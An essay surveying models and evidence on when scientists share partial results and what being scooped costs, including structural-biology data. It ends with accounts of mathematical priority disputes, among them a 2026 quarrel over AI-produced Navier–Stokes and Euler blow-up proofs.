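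In *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, the philosopher Boyer (2013) models two equally able scientists working through a chain of publishable steps in a fixed order. In each period, each scientist completes the next step with the same probability $p$. Publishing a step earns its reward but instantly lets the competitor catch up. Boyer chose this last assumption to be unfavourable to publishing, since real authors usually keep some know-how to themselves. Even so, he proves that when all steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, a selfish scientist does better to publish each step at once than to save everything for the end, whether the chain is short or long.

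The result changes when the steps are unequal. With two steps worth $v_1$ and $v_2$, Boyer shows that the scientist should hold back the first if and only if

$$v_2 > \frac{2-p}{1-p}\,v_1.$$

In this model, when research is hard and $p$ is small, a researcher should hold back a partial result only if the final step is worth more than about twice the intermediate one. If the rewards are equal, she should hold back whenever the next step is more than about twice as easy as the one she has just completed.

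Boyer's example is the laser, where going public early both helped and hurt Schawlow and Townes. They had also applied for a patent in 1958, and the patent office refused a similar application that Gordon Gould filed in March 1959 because theirs came first. Had they kept quiet, they would probably have lost the patent to independent rediscovery. But publishing lowered their chance of building the first laser, which Theodore Maiman did in May 1960. Boyer thinks it is hard to say whether they chose well.

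The limit on difficulty matters most for machine-speed extension, because AI can make the last step the easy one. Suppose the author and the rival can both finish within a week by using the same AI system, while finding the partial result takes either of them a year. The illustrative model then gives a threshold of 25, so the author should almost never post before she finishes. Boyer worried less about this situation than about a large final reward, since an easy step will soon be done, so the community will not wait long. This reasoning holds if the author can use the AI system herself. An author who can't may hold her result for a year, even though others could complete it in a week.

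Boyer also thought that authors would publish a small step together with the next one, until the bundles were of similar size. If that is right, authors who could finish proofs faster would post fewer preprints of half-proofs and more of whole theorems.

The computer scientists Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, allow any number of researchers with different abilities. Each step goes to the first person to share its solution, and each person can delay sharing for as long as she likes. For a project whose steps come in a fixed order, they show when everyone does best to share at once, provided that the others do so too. For two steps and two researchers the condition is

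$$\frac{a}{b} \ge \frac{r_1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{m}{m+r_1},$$

where $\rho$ is the rival's rate of finding the partial result and $r_1$ the rate of finishing from there. This matches the threshold of the illustrative model exactly if the rival's average time from scratch, $1/r_0$, is the time to find the partial result plus the time to finish. Before AI, for example, the rival's five years would consist of three years to find what the preprint contains and two years to complete the theorem.

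AI discourages posting when it raises the fraction $r_1/\rho$, which compares how fast the rival finishes with how fast the rival could have reached the author's present position. The fraction grows when AI speeds up completing arguments more than finding the ideas that start them, shrinks when AI speeds up finding those ideas more, and stays the same when it speeds up both equally.

Banerjee and colleagues give an example with two equally able researchers, in which the second step takes twice as long as the first. If the reward for the second step is less than four times the reward for the first, each researcher does better by sharing the first step, whatever the other does. Above that ratio, both withhold it.

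They also find that sharing is worthwhile if rewards are roughly proportional to difficulty. How far rewards can depart from exact proportionality depends on the strongest researcher's share of the total ability. With ten equal researchers, that share is a tenth, so a partial result that took as long as the remaining step will take needs to earn only a tenth of that step's reward. If one participant has half of the total ability, the partial result needs to earn half. A company with a much stronger model than anyone else's would be such a participant, and would have the most to gain from not sharing.

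The result is less reassuring when people can form groups. To stop nine of the ten from privately pooling their results without the tenth, a partial result as hard as the final step must earn nine tenths as much. But a few people who promise in advance to share everything can make sharing the only stable outcome, if together they are at least as able as any single competitor. Banerjee and colleagues see something like this in Polymath, an online project in which mathematicians solve open problems in public discussion. A core group committed to openness and others followed.

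If all the reward goes to the last step of a long project, researchers keep their partial results to themselves and repeat each other's work. Banerjee and colleagues show that this can lengthen the project by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

### Whether credit alone can keep scientists sharing

Heesen independently developed nearly the same game as Banerjee and colleagues, and uses it to explain why scientists share at all. He assumes that credit is proportional to difficulty, or that earlier steps get relatively more. Formally, $c_j\lambda_{ij} \ge c_{j'}\lambda_{ij'}$ for every scientist $i$ and any step $j$ that comes before $j'$, where $c_j$ is the credit for step $j$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ is scientist $i$'s speed on it. He proves that under this condition, everybody shares every step immediately in the only equilibrium, and anyone who deviates from it loses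 credit.

In one of his examples, two scientists compete for two steps worth 16 points of credit each, and one of them is three times as fast as the other. If both share, they can expect 24 and 8 points. The fast scientist would prefer that neither shared, because they could then expect 27 and 5. But the slow one always does better by sharing, and once she shares, the fast one also does better by sharing. In the other example, the two scientists are equally fast and the second step takes a third as long as the first. Each can expect 16 points if both share, but either can expect 17 by withholding while the other shares. The only equilibrium is for neither to share.

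An AI system that makes finishing easier than starting moves research from the first example towards the second. Heesen notes that his condition may fail in practice because scientists often reward a contribution for its social value, which need not match its difficulty, and because whoever completes the last step may get a large share of the credit. In principle, the community could restore the balance by giving much less credit for a last step that took a machine three hours.

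Heesen also considers scientists who, instead of calculating any of this, mostly repeat what they did last time, occasionally try something else, and keep it if it earned them more credit. Under his credit condition, they end up sharing almost all the time. If the condition failed, the same habit would presumably lead them to withhold, though scientists across a field might take some years to notice that withholding had become the better choice.

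Strevens gives less weight to individual credit. He argues that every scientist would gain by signing a contract to share everything. In his model, scientists may all fail to finish a project, and sharing makes success more likely, which adds enough credit for everyone to gain. In Heesen's model, somebody always finishes, so one scientist's gain is another's loss. Heesen accepts that real projects sometimes fail and that Strevens's model is arguably more realistic on this point.

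Even if the contract is better than no sharing, it might not be the best available. According to *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a blog post that compares the two accounts, Strevens replies that only a few kinds of contract are practical at this scale. For instance, a contract to share equal amounts would require people to agree on what counts as a unit of information.

The two accounts point to different weaknesses when machines complete partial results. If Heesen is right, sharing survives without enforcement but depends on credit matching a problem's difficulty, which AI can change quickly. On Strevens's account, sharing depends on mutual expectations that bind members of the community. A hobbyist with a chatbot has not agreed to this contract, even implicitly. AI may also shrink the contract's benefit, since problems that machines can solve alone are less likely to go unsolved.

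The disagreement matters most for work too small to publish. Heesen's argument covers only results that could be published as papers. Strevens objects that raw data, details of methods and half-formed ideas would then stay hidden. Heesen replies that scientists do share such things much less, and suggests giving credit for them if the community wants to see them. In both models, a scientist whose remark over coffee sets off a machine search gets no credit unless a norm or rule provides some.

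### Posting sooner and checking less

All of these models treat a result as either done or not done, but authors also choose how long to keep improving their work. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) study researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop each idea before disclosing it. Waiting improves the work, but another researcher may claim priority in the meantime. They prove that there is exactly one equilibrium when two researchers are equally able. Disclosure ends the race in this model, so it covers the risk that someone else discloses the same idea first, but not the risk that others use a disclosed result to reach the next one first.

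AI could make researchers better at discovering ideas or better at developing them, and Bobtcheff and colleagues find that these improvements have contrasting effects on quality. When researchers differ in efficiency, the more efficient one always lets ideas mature longer. An academic competing with a company that has a stronger AI model would then publish sooner, with less time for checking.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) extends this model by letting scientists choose how much to invest in starting a project. Important projects attract more competitors, so the extended model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work. Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public repository of the structures of proteins and other large molecules, with objective measures of each structure's quality. They ranked the structures by importance, which they predicted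 from what scientists knew about each protein beforehand. Teams finished structures near the top of this ranking more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of important proteins might be lower quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about being first. The link between importance and low quality was weaker among these groups. In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers also expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks when Hill and Stein described a project as very competitive.

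Faster rediscovery would therefore probably make preprints rougher as well as earlier. Mathematicians can offset some of this by having a computer check their proofs, but when a biologist skips a control experiment, the next laboratory has to find out whether the result holds.

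## What being scooped costs, and how much scientists fear it

In most fields it is hard to measure how much credit researchers lose by finishing second. Teams that come second often abandon their papers, and two papers on the same question usually differ too much in method for anyone to say that one scooped the other. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided both problems by studying structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Their *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* gives the best available estimate of the credit lost.

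### Races that the teams did not know about

Two teams that study the same protein are looking for the same answer. Nearly all journals require teams to upload the finished structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The Data Bank records the date of the deposit but keeps the structure secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If a team never publishes, the Data Bank releases the structure after a year, so Hill and Stein could also see projects that teams finished but never published.

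They counted a race whenever two or more teams deposited structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before any of those structures became public. The team whose structure came out first won. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a structure on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Leiden had collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine did. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, and over the next five years Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

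The comparison is only fair if losing teams resemble winning ones. They were not perfectly matched, since 28 percent of winning projects and 22 percent of losing ones came from universities ranked in the world's top 50. But the structures were about equally good. Based on the teams' track records, winners should have received only about 6 percent more citations than if a coin toss had decided each race. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

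### What the losing team loses

Winners published 88 percent of their projects, and losers published 2.6 percentage points fewer. Losing teams were also about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. Hill and Stein found that the losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one over five years, or about 44 percent of all citations to the two papers. In economic models of such races, the loser usually gets nothing.

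Where the papers were published accounts for most of the citation gap. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein adjusted for journal. Of the scooped papers that did appear in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. One publisher would share its data only anonymously because it did not want public evidence that it published scooped papers.

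The penalty also grows with delay. Losing papers published within a month of the winning paper received as many citations as it did, while those about eight months behind received half as many. Some of that difference may come from the kind of team that takes longer, rather than from the delay itself.

These figures describe teams that had already finished. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took about 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams that lost after depositing. They were more likely to add further structures to the paper, to write about what the protein does, and to use the winner's structure as a template for their own. Their papers received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers. The true average loss at this stage is probably larger, because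 the data don't include teams that gave up before depositing anything.

An appendix to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* explains why some teams slow down after being scooped. The scientist weighs the credit she loses with each further month against the value that more work would add. In one worked example, a rival publishes just as she begins a project she had planned to spend a year on. If her research costs stay the same, she cuts the project to about 0.7 years. If the rival's paper halves them, she extends it to about 1.6 years and produces something more ambitious. She could also drop the project if no version of it is worth finishing.

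### Who loses most

Losing a race does the most harm to scientists early in their careers. Hill and Stein compared members of winning and losing teams over the next five years, excluding the papers from the race itself. They defined novices as scientists who had published their first paper within the previous seven years. About 47 percent of novices on winning teams published again in the life sciences, compared with about 41 percent of those on losing teams. Among more experienced scientists, the difference was less than one percentage point.

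Novices on losing teams also received 34 percent fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16 percent fewer for experienced scientists. Ten years after the race, the differences were smaller and the estimates less precise. Hill and Stein had no data on who held a permanent post, but a student or postdoctoral researcher who must find a new job within two or three years can't wait ten years for the effect to shrink.

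Reputation also affects how citations are divided between competing teams. Hill and Stein estimated each team's reputation from its publication record and university, then split the teams into a better-known half and a less-known half. When the two teams in a race had similar reputations, the team that published first received about 55 percent of the citations. A well-known team that beat a less-known one received 65 percent, while a less-known team that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. The quality of the structures did not explain the difference, so readers and editors were probably using the names on the paper as a guide.

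The study doesn't show whether small groups suffer more than large ones. Losing teams had about as many authors as winning teams.

### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists and received 822 replies. They asked each to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. They then asked respondents to suppose that a competitor had published in *Science*, and to say whether they would abandon the manuscript, how likely it was to be published, and how many citations it would receive if the competitor's paper received 100.

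The table compares the average answers with what happened to real projects. Its last column covers only the races most like the imaginary one, those where a team lost soon after depositing and at least one of the two papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

| | What biologists expected | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
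| Chance that the losing paper is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives a rough comparison of expected and actual losses. These biologists expected a finished project to lose about 16 percent of its citations, on average, to the risk of a late scoop. The actual loss was about 1 percent, even for the most similar projects.

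Some of the gap may come from how the figures were measured. Only 9 percent of the biologists replied, and those worried about being scooped may have been more likely to do so. Respondents might also have counted a paper on a related protein as a scoop, which Hill and Stein's definition excludes. Hill and Stein's 3 percent also covers only the last few months of a project. Among the scoops for which they could date the experiments, nearly two-thirds happened before the losing team had deposited its structure.

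Even when the risk of being scooped is small for each project, many scientists can be scooped at some point in their careers. Hill and Stein cite a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, published in 1974, in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once. A third were moderately or very concerned about being scooped on their current work. At 3 percent per project, a scientist would need about 36 projects to have a two-thirds chance of being scooped at least once, which is not many over a long career in a field where people publish several papers a year. The 3 percent and two-thirds figures come from different eras and fields, so the calculation shows only that both could be right.

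Scientists decide whether to share based on what they expect to happen, so an exaggerated fear of being scooped can change their behaviour as much as a justified one. In the illustrative model above, suppose that AI speeds up only extension, that the two steps are worth one unit of credit each, and that the author finishes her proof and publishes it even if she loses. If losers get no credit, withholding beats posting by 0.65 units. If losers get 79 percent as much credit as winners, as in the Protein Data Bank, the advantage shrinks to 0.14, and a few useful comments on a preprint might outweigh it. But an author who expects to get only 41 percent, as the surveyed biologists did, will expect an advantage of 0.38 and may well withhold her work.

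Experience does little to correct such beliefs. Scientists hear about the dramatic cases but not about the 95 percent of structures that no rival was racing to finish, and those who withhold their work never find out what would have happened if they had shared it. The average outcome is also a poor guide for someone who could be badly hurt by a single bad one. A doctoral student with one main project might reasonably refuse a risk that a professor with ten projects would accept.

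In the same 2019 survey, 80 percent of respondents said they rarely or never circulated findings as a preprint before journal publication. Fear of being scooped may be one reason, but crystallographers also have a long tradition of secrecy. Still, losses from preprints seem uncommon. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that about 2 percent of respondents to a bioRxiv survey had lost priority or their preferred journal by posting one.

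### Rushed work

Fear of a rival can also make a scientist work less carefully. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein also used the structural genomics groups as a comparison to estimate how much competition rushes work on important proteins. They estimate that competition made teams finish highly promising structures more than four months sooner than unpromising ones and lowered their quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this a conservative estimate because the structural genomics groups may care somewhat about priority too.

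In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, structural biologists who imagined being "fairly confident" that another team was working on a very similar project expected to finish in 11 months, while those who imagined no such competitor expected to take 17. That comparison comes from 309 structural biologists. The full survey drew 8,237 complete responses from fields as different as ecology, condensed-matter physics and social psychology, and the imagined rival shortened the expected time in every field.

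Researchers may not act as they say they would, but *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* reports a similar tendency in an experiment where people played a game instead of describing their plans.

Scientists probably overestimate how often they have competitors. In the same survey, structural biologists put the chance of a rival team at 57 percent when they imagined a project bound for a middling journal and at 72 percent when they imagined one bound for a top journal. Among the real structures in the study, the share involved in races ranged from about 6 percent for the least promising to just over 10 percent for the most promising. Many rivals never finish, so the real share of projects with competitors must be higher, but probably not high enough to match the scientists' estimates.

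Rushing does the most harm when nobody can build on the rushed work. Hill and Stein's example of work that others can build on is a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 kinds of bird, which the ornithologist Charles Sibley published in 1960. If he had rushed it out with half as many, someone else could have added the rest. By contrast, a biologist who wants a sharper protein structure usually has to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment. Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but Hill and Stein estimate that repeating the work has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

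### How much scientists shared before AI was the rival

Structural biology is unusually secretive, but scientists in many other fields have shared unfinished work fairly freely. The broadest evidence comes from *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. In seven of the nine, more scientists disclosed results before publication than did not. *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* (Sing Chawla, 2018) reports that more than two-thirds had done so at least once, mostly to get feedback from colleagues. Mathematicians, social scientists, biologists and agricultural researchers had the highest rates, at around 75 percent.

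Mathematicians were therefore among the most open scientists shortly before AI systems became able to finish their partial results. But some researchers in the survey left crucial results out of their public presentations, so the figures overstate how much a rival could have learned.

Scientists may also overestimate how secretive their colleagues are. Bernd Pulverer, head of scientific publications at the European Molecular Biology Organization, told Physics World that he had thought biologists were fairly cautious about disclosing results early and was surprised to learn how much they shared.

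Scientists also hold things back after publishing, when nobody can scoop the paper itself any more. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues received survey data from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities that had received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health in 1998, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind published findings, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years. That figure counts anyone who was refused even once, so it isn't the share of requests refused. In a 2000 survey by Campbell and colleagues, cited in *Codifying Collegiality*, 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of other life scientists reported withholding data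 themselves.

KevinMD (2011) reports that geneticists who refused to share data did so because it took too much effort and because they wanted to protect papers that they or their students might still write. They worried little about commercial value, but feared that someone else would use their data to extend their work before they did.

Withholding is particularly harmful to junior researchers. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences at 50 American universities. Twenty-three percent had asked for information, data, materials or programming and been refused. According to Lab Online's *Secret science business*, about half of the respondents said withholding had harmed the progress of their own or their group's research, and a third said it had harmed their education. Some of those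 who were refused had abandoned a line of research. If AI makes established scientists more secretive, young researchers could therefore be harmed in two ways, because they suffer most from being scooped and also depend on what others share.

### When the rival has an AI system

The finding that scooped scientists keep 44 percent of the citations applies to people who had finished their work. A mathematician who posts half a proof and sees a machine complete it three days later has no finished theorem to publish. Her position is closer to that of the biologists who were still analysing their data when their rivals published. Their losses are harder to measure because some of them may have given up.

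She may also find it harder than a biologist would to save the project. Hill and Stein point out that repeating an experiment may still have value, so a scooped paper in biology might get more attention than one in pure mathematics. A second proof of the same theorem is valuable mainly if it explains something the first does not. But she already has credit for her half-proof, whereas the scooped biologists had published nothing.

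Priority is also harder to defend for an author who has posted only half a proof. Hill and Stein describe a problem that Dasgupta and David identified: a team that comes second can't prove that it would have succeeded without reading the first team's paper. In structural biology, sealed deposits solve this because their dates show that the losing team had finished before the winner's structure became public. A preprint of half a proof shows how far its author had got when she posted it, but it doesn't show that she would have found the rest.

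How much she loses then depends on how soon she can follow. If she can use a comparable AI system, she may have a complete proof within weeks. In the Protein Data Bank, papers published that close together received equal numbers of citations. An author without such a system might be a year behind, and structural biologists lost half their citations after much shorter delays. For authors with access, machine-speed extension could even reduce the penalty for each lost race.

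The rival's reputation probably matters too. If readers treat a leading AI company as they treated well-known laboratories, a little-known author scooped by one would keep about a third of the citations. An established mathematician scooped by a hobbyist with a chatbot might keep more than half, though nobody has measured either case. Readers may also give a machine's proof less credit than a person's because it took so little effort, which would leave more credit for the author of the partial result.

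Machine-speed research could change how often scientists are scooped far more than how much each scoop harms them. Structural biologists rarely lost a race late in a project, because a rival had to grow crystals and solve the structure independently, which took months or years. A company can run a model on thousands of problems at once. If a doctoral student has three projects and the chance of being scooped on each rises from 3 percent to 30 percent, the chance of being scooped on at least one rises from 9 percent to 66 percent. The 30 percent is invented, though close to what the surveyed biologists already expected. Even if each scoop did no more harm than before, the fear that was exaggerated in 2019 would then be about right.

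Scientists could also lose several projects at once. A student whose three projects all come from the same list of open problems might lose all of them in one week, when a company releases its results. A biologist who was scooped on one protein could usually turn to another, but a mathematician who lost all three projects might have to change fields.

Scientists used to avoid some races by agreement. Early crystallographers were a small community with an honour system that discouraged them from working on a structure when they knew somebody else had started on it. According to Hill and Stein, the system broke down as the field grew larger and more competitive. Mathematicians who rely on similar courtesy now face rivals who may not know the custom and can finish a problem before anyone has time to tell them that someone else is working on it.

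## Priority disputes over who finished the work

Mathematicians disputed who had finished a piece of work long before AI systems could do such work. In two well-known cases, from the 1940s and the 2000s, the people who took up a partial result had seen much of its author's mathematics, whereas in the September 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI began with a rumour.

### Selberg's formula

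The prime number theorem describes how the primes thin out. Up to a large number $x$, there are roughly $x/\log x$ of them. Two mathematicians proved this independently in 1896 using complex analysis, and the English number theorist G. H. Hardy later doubted that anyone could manage without it. In March 1948 Atle Selberg, a Norwegian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, found a formula that made such an "elementary" proof look possible:

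$$\vartheta(x)\log x+\sum_{p\le x}\log p\;\vartheta\!\left(\frac{x}{p}\right)=2x\log x+O(x).$$

Here $p$ runs over the primes, $\vartheta(x)$ is the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to $x$, and $O(x)$ is an error no larger than a constant times $x$. The prime number theorem is equivalent to $\vartheta(x)/x$ tending to 1. Let $a$ and $A$ be the lowest and highest values that this ratio keeps approaching as $x$ grows. Selberg could show that $a+A=2$, so to prove the theorem he still had to show that $a=A$.

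That summer he explained some of his recent work to a Hungarian visitor, Paul Turán, and then left for Canada for about nine days. Selberg later wrote that he had given Turán the formula but not its proof, and had not mentioned that he hoped to use it on the prime number theorem. Turán presented Selberg's work to a small group that included Paul Erdős. Erdős soon used the formula to prove that, for any fixed $c>0$, a substantial number of primes lie between $x$ and $(1+c)x$ once $x$ is large enough. He told Selberg, who combined this result with his own two days later to complete the first elementary proof of the theorem.

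Erdős expected a joint paper, but Selberg wanted each of them to publish his own work. Selberg then found a second proof that did not need Erdős's result and published it alone in 1949. Erdős published a separate account, in which he credited Selberg with the formula and the first complete proof. Hermann Weyl, a senior professor at the Institute, sided with Selberg. According to a story that mathematicians still tell, somebody who did not recognise Selberg told him that Erdős and another man, whose name the speaker had forgotten, had found an elementary proof. Erdős was much better known than Selberg, and Hill and Stein found that famous teams in structural biology had the same advantage in getting credit.

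Selberg received a Fields Medal in 1950, and Erdős won the American Mathematical Society's Cole Prize in 1951, largely for his paper on the method. They never wrote a paper together, although Erdős had about 500 co-authors. Selberg kept most of the credit partly because Erdős told him about the new step immediately, which let Selberg finish the proof himself. An author who hears from a rival only after the rival has proved the theorem cannot do the same.

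### Perelman's preprints

Between November 2002 and July 2003, the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three preprints, 68 pages in all, that outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Henri Poincaré had asked in 1904 whether a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be topologically a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman built on a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun in 1982, which used a process that smooths out a space's curvature much as heat spreads through metal. Hamilton had been unable to deal with the places where the curvature becomes infinite, and Perelman found a way to do so.

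Perelman never submitted the preprints to a journal, and he left many details for the reader. Three pairs of mathematicians spent years filling in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes online from 2003, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book. In June 2006, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published *A Complete Proof of the Poincaré and Geometrization Conjectures*, a paper of more than 300 pages, in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics*. They called the proof the "crowning achievement" of Hamilton and Perelman's theory.

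Some of their supporters went further. That August, *The New Yorker* reported that the Chinese mathematician Yang Le had given Hamilton over 50 percent of the credit, Perelman about 25 percent and Chinese mathematicians about 30 percent, a total of more than 100 percent. Most specialists disagreed, and the International Mathematical Union awarded Perelman a Fields Medal the same month. Readers also noticed that Cao and Zhu had reproduced an argument from Kleiner and Lott's notes almost word for word. Cao and Zhu apologised, and in December they posted a revised version whose title attributed the proof to Hamilton and Perelman.

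Perelman refused the Fields Medal. In 2010 he also refused a million-dollar prize for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. He had already left his post in St Petersburg and largely withdrawn from mathematics. He told *The New Yorker* that he was disappointed in his colleagues' ethical standards, particularly how readily honest mathematicians tolerated dishonest ones.

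His dated preprints protected his priority well. Experts took more than three years to work through them, and during that time people in the field learned whose ideas they were. If a machine had posted a complete, polished proof a week after his first preprint, many readers might have first learned of the theorem from the machine's version.

### A published method for fluids

The prize that Perelman refused was for one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 with a million dollars for each. Another of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

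$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ an outside force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Researchers often study these equations alongside the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction and come from setting $\nu=0$.

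Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the problem, which allows four kinds of solution. Under options A and B, the solver proves that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, either in unbounded space or in a periodic setting. Under C and D, the solver finds a flow that breaks down in one of those settings, and the solver may apply a smooth outside force.

Most specialists worked on the problem without a force, but Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked on the version with one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they construct an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. But combining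 the layers made the force rough, so the result did not satisfy the Clay conditions. The remaining task was to find layers that would add up to a smooth force.

This was a partial result with a published method and an obvious next step. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, set out to take that step with Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture in July. Both describe the work as a private collaboration that involved neither employer. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

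For most of a year they made slow progress. Then, on 15 August 2026, they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that rise or sink because of differences in density. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had a Lean version by 22 August and began rewriting the argument so that other mathematicians could follow it. They also believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it in Lean.

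### The rumour and the 88 hours

While Buckmaster and Alpöge were rewriting, word got out that something important had been solved. The public version was wrong in nearly every detail. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from those days, includes a "prediction" by Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. Curran's post drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, heard that the original rumour had Claude proving both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, "true". Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither, and their Euler result suggested that smooth flows could break down. Glazer also found that none of the OpenAI people spreading the rumour could trace it to a source outside the company.

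OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Since 28 August it had been training a new internal model, which had done unusually well on mathematics. The rumour and these results led OpenAI to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others.

OpenAI divided the agents, copies of the model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, into groups. It gave options A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and options C and D to others. It also set easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each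 group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once.

On Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, that group found a flow satisfying option C and also established D. A smooth force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Live Science reports that they estimated a similar effort would have cost a customer 15 million dollars.

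### The talks and the hurried publication

The two sides began exchanging messages before OpenAI had its proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, said that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee on Wednesday 2 September. Buckmaster wrote to an OpenAI mathematician the next day to say that the rumour was probably about him, that the work was personal, and that he and Alpöge would publish soon. The reply offered computing power and asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. Buckmaster proposed talking the following week.

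Once OpenAI had checked its proof, Bubeck texted Alpöge that an internal model had solved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", and that OpenAI cared most about recognising the pair's priority. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, the message also read, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." OpenAI then believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, but it learned that they had solved Euler on two calls with Buckmaster on Sunday 6 September, neither of which included Alpöge.

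OpenAI made two main proposals. Either the pair could publish their Euler result first and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day, or Buckmaster could write a new paper presenting OpenAI's proof. He declined both. The conversation became hostile, and after Buckmaster said he would make the matter public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career.

Shortly before midnight on Monday 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their three results with a four-page statement by Buckmaster about the calls. The third result concerned fluids moving through porous material. They had wanted several more weeks to make the proofs readable, and Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI published its solution the next day. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and said it did not intend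 to claim the Millennium Prize.

A Caltech group under Anima Anandkumar also released work on the Euler equations within three hours of the pair. The group had spent much of the year on the case without a force, using a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. Tao noted that a rigorous proof of stability, central to that approach, was still missing. Few people paid attention to the work during the quarrel.

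### What the two sides accept and what they dispute

The two sides don't dispute the order of events, but they disagree about what explains them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof before OpenAI started work, and OpenAI started because of a rumour that turned out to be about them. Its agents then solved the Clay version of Navier–Stokes. The pair had put their drafts into an OpenAI product. On the calls, Bubeck raised Alpöge's employer as an obstacle to joint authorship.

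| Point in dispute | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI had heard | Information about their progress had reached the company | A rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved |
| Why OpenAI's agents used an outside force | Almost nobody else was working on that route, so its choice raised suspicion | Separate groups of agents tried every version of the problem |
| Human contribution to OpenAI's proof | A whole team worked on it and tried several approaches | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute much mathematics |
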